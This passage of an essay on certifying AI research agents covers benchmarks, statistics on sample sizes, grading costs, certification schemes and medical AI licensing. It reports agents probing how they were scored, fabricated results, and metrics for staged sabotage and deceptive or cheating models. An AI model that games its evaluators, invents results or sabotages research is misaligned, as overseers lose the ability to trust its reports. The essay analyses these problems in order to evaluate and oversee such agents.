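Time is also an incomplete measure of research. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value, meaning what the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. People may use AI to quickly do extra tasks that were not worth doing before, which raises their speed more than the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but this estimate is also self-reported.

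Faster coding may do less for research than it seems to. If coding takes a share $c$ of a researcher's time and becomes $s$ times faster while nothing else changes, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}.$$

If researchers spend half their time coding, making coding ten times faster makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would at most double its speed. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument in a personal post and notes that some colleagues disagree. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that AI generates half of Google's new code. The argument is a reason to interpret such figures cautiously.

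Developers still use people's guesses about how they would have done without AI. Mowshowitz cites an exercise from the Mythos 5.2 system card in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a task on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. A comparison group without the model would give a firmer answer. The time saved is also a poor measure of quality, since no report in these exercises has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

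Even a perfect trial of people with and without AI measures what people and AI achieve together. Chan and colleagues recommend adding a third group in which the AI works alone. If people with AI do far better than AI alone, some of the competence comes from the people, and a certificate for the agent should not include it. The gap will depend on how expert the people are, so researchers need to report that expertise as well.

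### Requests from real research projects

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, tested what agents deliver partway through real projects when no person corrects them. They collected records from researchers who had used agents in their own work and chose 75 requests, such as repairing model-training code or restructuring a paper. For each one, they restored the project's files as they were when the request was made, including outdated versions and failed attempts, and summarised the earlier instructions that still applied. The agent carried out the request, and another AI model graded the result against a hidden checklist averaging 15.6 items.

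GPT-6.1 Sol met every item in 66% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 57%. The other five models did so in less than 40%. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, did so in 38%, although its developer reports a score of 93% on a version of PaperBench that assesses code without running it.

Sol met 93% of the items on average. If its missed items had been spread evenly and independently across tasks, it would have completed only about 31% of the tasks, so the missed items must have been concentrated in a minority of tasks. In 47 of its 76 failed attempts, Sol missed only one or two items.

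One or two items can matter a great deal. In one task, agents had to repair the training of a model that matches images to three-dimensional scans. Two attempts got the training running again. One passed all 20 items, but the other passed only 16 because it had changed how the method measured errors and labelled overlapping regions. That program no longer implemented the method in the paper, but a busy researcher might have accepted it because it ran.

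Agents often missed requirements that the latest request did not repeat. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each passed about 69% of the time when the checklist covered only the stated deliverables and general professional standards. When it also included earlier decisions and requirements found in the project's files, they passed 40%, 32% and 28% of the time. In ordinary use, a researcher would catch some of these lapses and ask for fixes, so they would not appear in the finished project.

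The scores depend on which AI model is the judge. Lin and colleagues had two other models grade 9,874 items, and the two agreed on 93%, but the same model was stricter in 648 of the 715 disagreements. Changing the judge barely affected the ranking of the agents, but it could change the pass rates considerably, because a single failed item fails the whole task. Lin and colleagues have not yet compared the verdicts with independent human grading, and they give no scores for human researchers on the same requests.

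A certificate could report that GPT-6.1 Sol, with its Codex scaffold, fully met the requirements of about two-thirds of these requests. It should also state that each request was one step in a project that a person chose and directed.

### Fourteen measures of research automation

ARE-bench covers moments from past projects, but a developer could record all its agents' current work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated research and whether people can still oversee it. The table lists each metric and one way it could mislead.

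| Metric | What it records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Tests leave out unclear goals and long projects |
| Comparative trials | Results of people, AI, and both together | The gap depends on the people's expertise |
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage that a company's checks catch | Real sabotage may look different |
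| Misalignment tests | How often a model deceives or cheats in tests | Models may recognise a test |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Gains may have causes other than AI |
| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and productivity gains | People misjudge their own gains |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's reported role in choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate it |
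| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, designing experiments or reviewing AI work | Hours do not show quality or mental effort |
| Defects | Share of AI outputs with faults, by level of human review | Reviewers may miss faults |
| Subversion incidents | AI attempts to undermine real research | Undetected attempts go uncounted |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring also depends on funding |
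| Use of computing | Share of computing that goes to each research activity | Company priorities may change |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Prices and salaries also change |
| Permissions | Actions that AI may take with or without approval | Staff may not use the permissions |

Most of these describe a company more than an agent. The record of defects is probably the most useful for a credential, because it shows what reviewers had to fix as well as what they missed. It would also let a company compare the faults in lightly and heavily reviewed work.

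That comparison could mislead if staff most closely review the work they trust least, because heavily reviewed work might then contain more faults even if the reviews were effective. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which outputs to review thoroughly, at least where mistakes would do little harm. Faults in code usually appear sooner than faults in a scientific argument, which may take years to emerge and which experts may dispute.

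The records would be easier to interpret if companies agreed on what AI research involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first list of more than 60 tasks in six categories, much like the job analysis behind a licensing exam. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises, redirects it when needed and approves the result. These ratings are Epoch AI's judgement, but counts of how often people had to step in on each task could replace them.

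## What a certificate for an AI researcher would need

Records of how often people had to correct an agent would be useful evidence, but the certificate first needs a claim that can be tested, and "can do research" is too broad. For each of the six parts of research competence, the table gives a narrower claim, a test that could support it, and the evidence still missing.

| Part | Claim | Test that could support it | Evidence still missing |
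|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers new doctoral-level questions in a named field | Private exam questions, with the working graded | How well such scores predict an agent's research |
| Execution | Improves a working analysis towards a fixed goal | Scored research tasks with hidden data | Scores for competent researchers with the same time and tools |
| Use of evidence | Changes its conclusion when the data change | Edited datasets, scored by evidence-grounded accuracy | Results from long projects and from more fields |
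| Research judgement | Picks questions and plans worth pursuing | Shadow evaluations, and choices between proposals as in TASTE | A standard that rests on more than expert opinion |
| Honesty | Reports only what it did and found | A check of each paper against the agent's logs, as in Into the Unknown | Hundreds of independent tasks, and error rates for human papers |
| Reliability | Meets the standard on each new project | Many different projects in real use, with corrections recorded | Records of what supervisors had to fix |

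An agent could be useful without being certified in every row. A laboratory that chooses its own questions can use an agent with no certificate for judgement, as long as users know it lacks one. Honesty is the exception, because a supervisor who can't trust the agent's report has to redo the work.

### Why an average is the wrong total

If an examiner averaged the six scores, an agent that scored 95 on five tests and 40 on honesty would get 86, which looks like a comfortable pass even though only 40% of its reports are accurate. Claude Fable 5 was similarly uneven in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its papers passed the integrity check.

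An agent may compensate for gaps in its knowledge by searching the literature well. But good execution may make invented results more dangerous, because readers are less likely to doubt a polished report. Each test therefore needs its own passing score.

The drawback is that a larger share of fit agents will fail. For 95% of fit agents to pass six independent tests, a fit agent must have about a 99.1% chance of passing each one, since $0.95^{1/6} \approx 0.991$. That requires long tests, or a small, fixed number of retakes with new questions.

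### How many clean tasks are enough

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent tasks without a serious failure, such as an invented result. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

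*Into the Unknown* has 15 problems. An agent that completes all 15 without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes 59 tasks without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

Good agents will often fail a test that allows no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure. Examiners could instead set 93 tasks and allow one failure, which gives the same assurance about the 5% limit and raises that agent's chance of passing to 76%.

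Examiners also have to fix the number of tasks in advance. If they keep adding tasks until they see 59 clean ones in a row, even a bad agent will eventually pass. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) uses a statistical bound that stays valid however often the examiner checks the results. With this bound, an examiner needs 158 clean tasks to reach the 5% limit.

Repeating a question does not add an independent task. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of dataset, which makes up a tenth of its field. Fifteen randomly chosen questions will miss that kind of dataset 21% of the time ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$). If the examiner runs each question 20 times, the record may show 300 clean runs, but the chance of having missed the problem is still 21%. With 300 different randomly chosen questions, it would be practically zero.

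Most cases are less extreme. If $k$ questions are each run $m$ times, and two runs on the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on *Unsatz* imply a correlation of about 0.54 between attempts at the same problem. At that level, 20 runs on each of 15 questions are worth about 27 tasks, and a clean record would only rule out failure rates above 11%. Serious failures may be more or less correlated than failures to solve a problem, so examiners would have to measure this for themselves. Different questions can also overlap, for example when they come from the same laboratory or use the same dataset.

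### What expert grading would cost

Open-ended work needs expert graders who agree closely enough for their grades to be meaningful. Caban proposes that when scores decide whether a system goes into use, agreement should be at least 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no such statistic. The scores of two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.59. Averaging the scores of three committees would raise reliability to about 0.81, close to Caban's threshold, although the two measures are not identical.

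Suppose three committees grade each project, and each committee has three reviewers who spend four hours on the paper at $100 an hour. Grading then costs $3,600 per project, and the agent may spend another $3,000 on model use, the budget in the shadow evaluations. Fifteen projects would cost about $100,000. Three hundred would cost about $2 million and take 10,800 hours of grading, or about six years of full-time work for one expert. Each project also needs an unpublished research question that its graders already understand well, and finding 300 of these may be harder than funding the projects.

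Honesty is cheaper to test than judgement. If one auditor can compare a report with the agent's logs in four hours, checking 300 reports costs $120,000 plus the cost of the runs. A certificate could therefore use hundreds of tasks to test honesty and a few dozen to test judgement, as long as it states the wider margin of error for judgement.

### Questions and examiners

The questions must be unpublished, and they are hard to keep secret. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record every question, so examiners should either run the model on hardware they control or use each question only once. They should also keep the grading secret, since METR found that agents in a July 2026 evaluation tried to find out how they were being scored. Examiners should register every attempt before it begins, so that a developer cannot report only the passes.

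AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for AI agents, shows how difficult independence is. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. It covers security and reliability, among other things, but not research competence. Certification involves attacking the agent every quarter to find weaknesses and reviewing the company's controls every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that now shows the certificate's mark in its public registry.

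In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent the certificate covers. AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents.

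The reply is partly convincing, but it depends on losses that someone can trace and claim for. A false scientific result may mislead other researchers for years without producing an insurance claim. For a research certificate, it would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and a separate body assigned the examiners.

### Scope, expiry and retesting

A certificate should name a field, a model version and a scaffold. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a certificate that also covers an agent's prompts, tools and working environment. A third party would test the agent privately and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. Any change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate, though renewal might be quick after a minor update.

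The same proposal includes a test that would suit research agents. The agent first works alone. If it falls short of a set standard, a person approves or rejects its actions in the next round. The person gives more help in each later round until the agent succeeds. The test measures the least human involvement the agent needs, and a laboratory learns more from that than from the agent's unaided score alone.

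A certificate for the agent in the battery example might then read: "This model version, with this scaffold, completed 300 unpublished analyses of battery data from different laboratories with no serious reporting error. Its error rate on such work is probably below 1%. A person chose every question. This certificate is valid for 12 months or until the model or scaffold changes."

Developers change their systems so often that they will want to avoid a full retest each time. Usama and Qadir note that European and American regulators already accept some changes to AI systems if the developer declared them in advance. They tested whether updates stay within such declarations. Before training an update, the developer commits to the kind of input the update is meant to affect. Afterwards, the examiner gives the old and new versions the same questions and counts the decisions that changed on other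 kinds of input.

When a model was updated for one declared area, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were inside that area. One medical update raised a model's accuracy outside medicine by just 1.1 percentage points but changed 9.9% of its decisions there. Training the new version to copy the old one's decisions on ordinary prompts prevented much of this spread. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then enough to certify that no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed.

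That method works for multiple-choice decisions, so it might spare an agent from repeating the knowledge test. In open-ended chat, however, it could not certify any update. Grouping requests differently on the server changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model was unchanged. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. For now, an agent whose model has changed would need to repeat the tests of open-ended work.

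*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard that defines which changes to a software tool require a new qualification. An applicant who claims that a change does not require one must prove it. The paper recommends that AI governance documents also list the events that end their validity, set a time limit, and state who must start the review. Placing the burden of proof on the developer seems right for AI researchers too, because the developer knows what it changed.

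A certificate must also be revocable. Some failures, such as concealed fabrication, justify immediately suspending every copy of the agent. A single ordinary error, however, is weak evidence about an agent that handles thousands of projects. If an agent's certified failure rate is at most 1%, an audit of 300 projects should find about three failures or fewer. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so eight would be a reasonable trigger for withdrawal. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which is about online platforms that refuse certified agents, argues that emergency suspensions should have a time limit and logged technical reasons, and that developers should be able to appeal or seek recertification.

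### Proposals to license medical AI

The most developed proposals for licensing AI come from medicine. In November 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that regulators treat generative AI much like a clinician. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would pass exams, complete a supervised "residency" and receive a defined scope of practice. It would be retested on updated benchmarks every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence.

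Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific proposal in April 2026. Bergman said in an interview with Penn LDI that an AI would have to match the median human score on all three steps of the American medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision before receiving a licence for one setting, renewable every year or two. A new federal office would run the system and collect fees from developers.

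The exam is probably the least useful part of this plan, because a model can pass it without a doctor's clinical experience. Most of the evidence would have to come from the supervised period. Bergman's other requirement, that each hospital test the system on its own patients, makes sense for the same reason, and a laboratory could test an AI researcher on its own data.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call licensing a "clever thought experiment" but list problems it leaves open. Someone must still assess possible harms before a system treats anyone, liability for errors is unclear, and medical boards may lack the expertise to judge AI. People also disagree about whether supervision helps. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the head of the American Medical Association wants physicians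 to stay "in the loop", while Emanuel and co-authors argue in an August *JAMA* opinion piece that keeping them there may worsen outcomes.

Utah has tried something close to a staged licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs or combinations for 12 months. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state or the company can end the agreement at any time, and the company may not advertise it without permission.

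How much such a trial can establish depends on the number of cases. If the doctors found no serious error in the first 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 clean cases, the limit would be 0.24%, or up to 24 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The company's review plan measures how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no passing level. Prescription renewals are also unusually similar to each other, whereas a research agent might need years to complete 1,250 projects comparable enough to count together.

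The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately and objected that nobody had consulted it. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replies that each phase must prove consistently safe before the next begins. An advocate of licensing at Penn LDI still called Utah's approach a "haphazard template". WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state went further and let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case.

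The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of medical AI, would require a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule that narrows what AI may do. The aim is to stop doctors from restricting AI to protect their own incomes, a real risk in licensing, as the case of the Utah hair braider shows. But just over a third of the board could then block a restriction even after patients had been harmed. A certificate for research agents should make it at least as easy to narrow what an agent may do as to widen it.

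### Certifying the agent, the output or the organisation

All of these schemes certify an AI system. Some critics would rather check each result, or certify the organisation that uses the system.

Checking each output works best when the check is easy and conclusive, as with a computer-checked proof. Checking other outputs requires good records. The robot scientist Adam, which made discoveries in yeast genetics in the 2000s, logged its hypotheses in a form that others could audit. Recent systems often provide less. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% had any reported check that their results were new.

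Records of one run still can't show whether the conclusion depended on the data, as Zhang and Li proved. A reviewer with access to the agent can learn more by reversing the data and running the agent again. This makes each check more work, but it is worthwhile when a single result matters a great deal.

Certifying the agent makes more sense when one version does the same kind of work many times. At the prices above, a certificate based on 300 expert-graded projects costs as much as having the same committees review 550 reports. Reviewing every report is cheaper if a model will write only 100 before its developer replaces it, but a certificate could save a lot of money if the model will write 10,000, even with regular spot checks.

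It is better to certify organisations than agents when the agents change often and people choose the projects and correct the work. An inspector can examine whether a laboratory keeps logs, reviews important results and reports errors, whichever model it uses. Organisations can already be certified against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of whole AI companies with several levels of assurance, and considers alternatives to having the audited company pay. However, a well-run organisation can still use a bad agent, so Zeltser advises buyers to look for evidence about both.

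Because the battery laboratory has only one answer to check, it would do best to rerun the agent on altered data and repeat the most important measurements itself. A manufacturer that compares thousands of electrolytes a year cannot do that for each one. This gives it more reason to want a certified agent, and gives its customers more reason to ask who reviews the agent's work.
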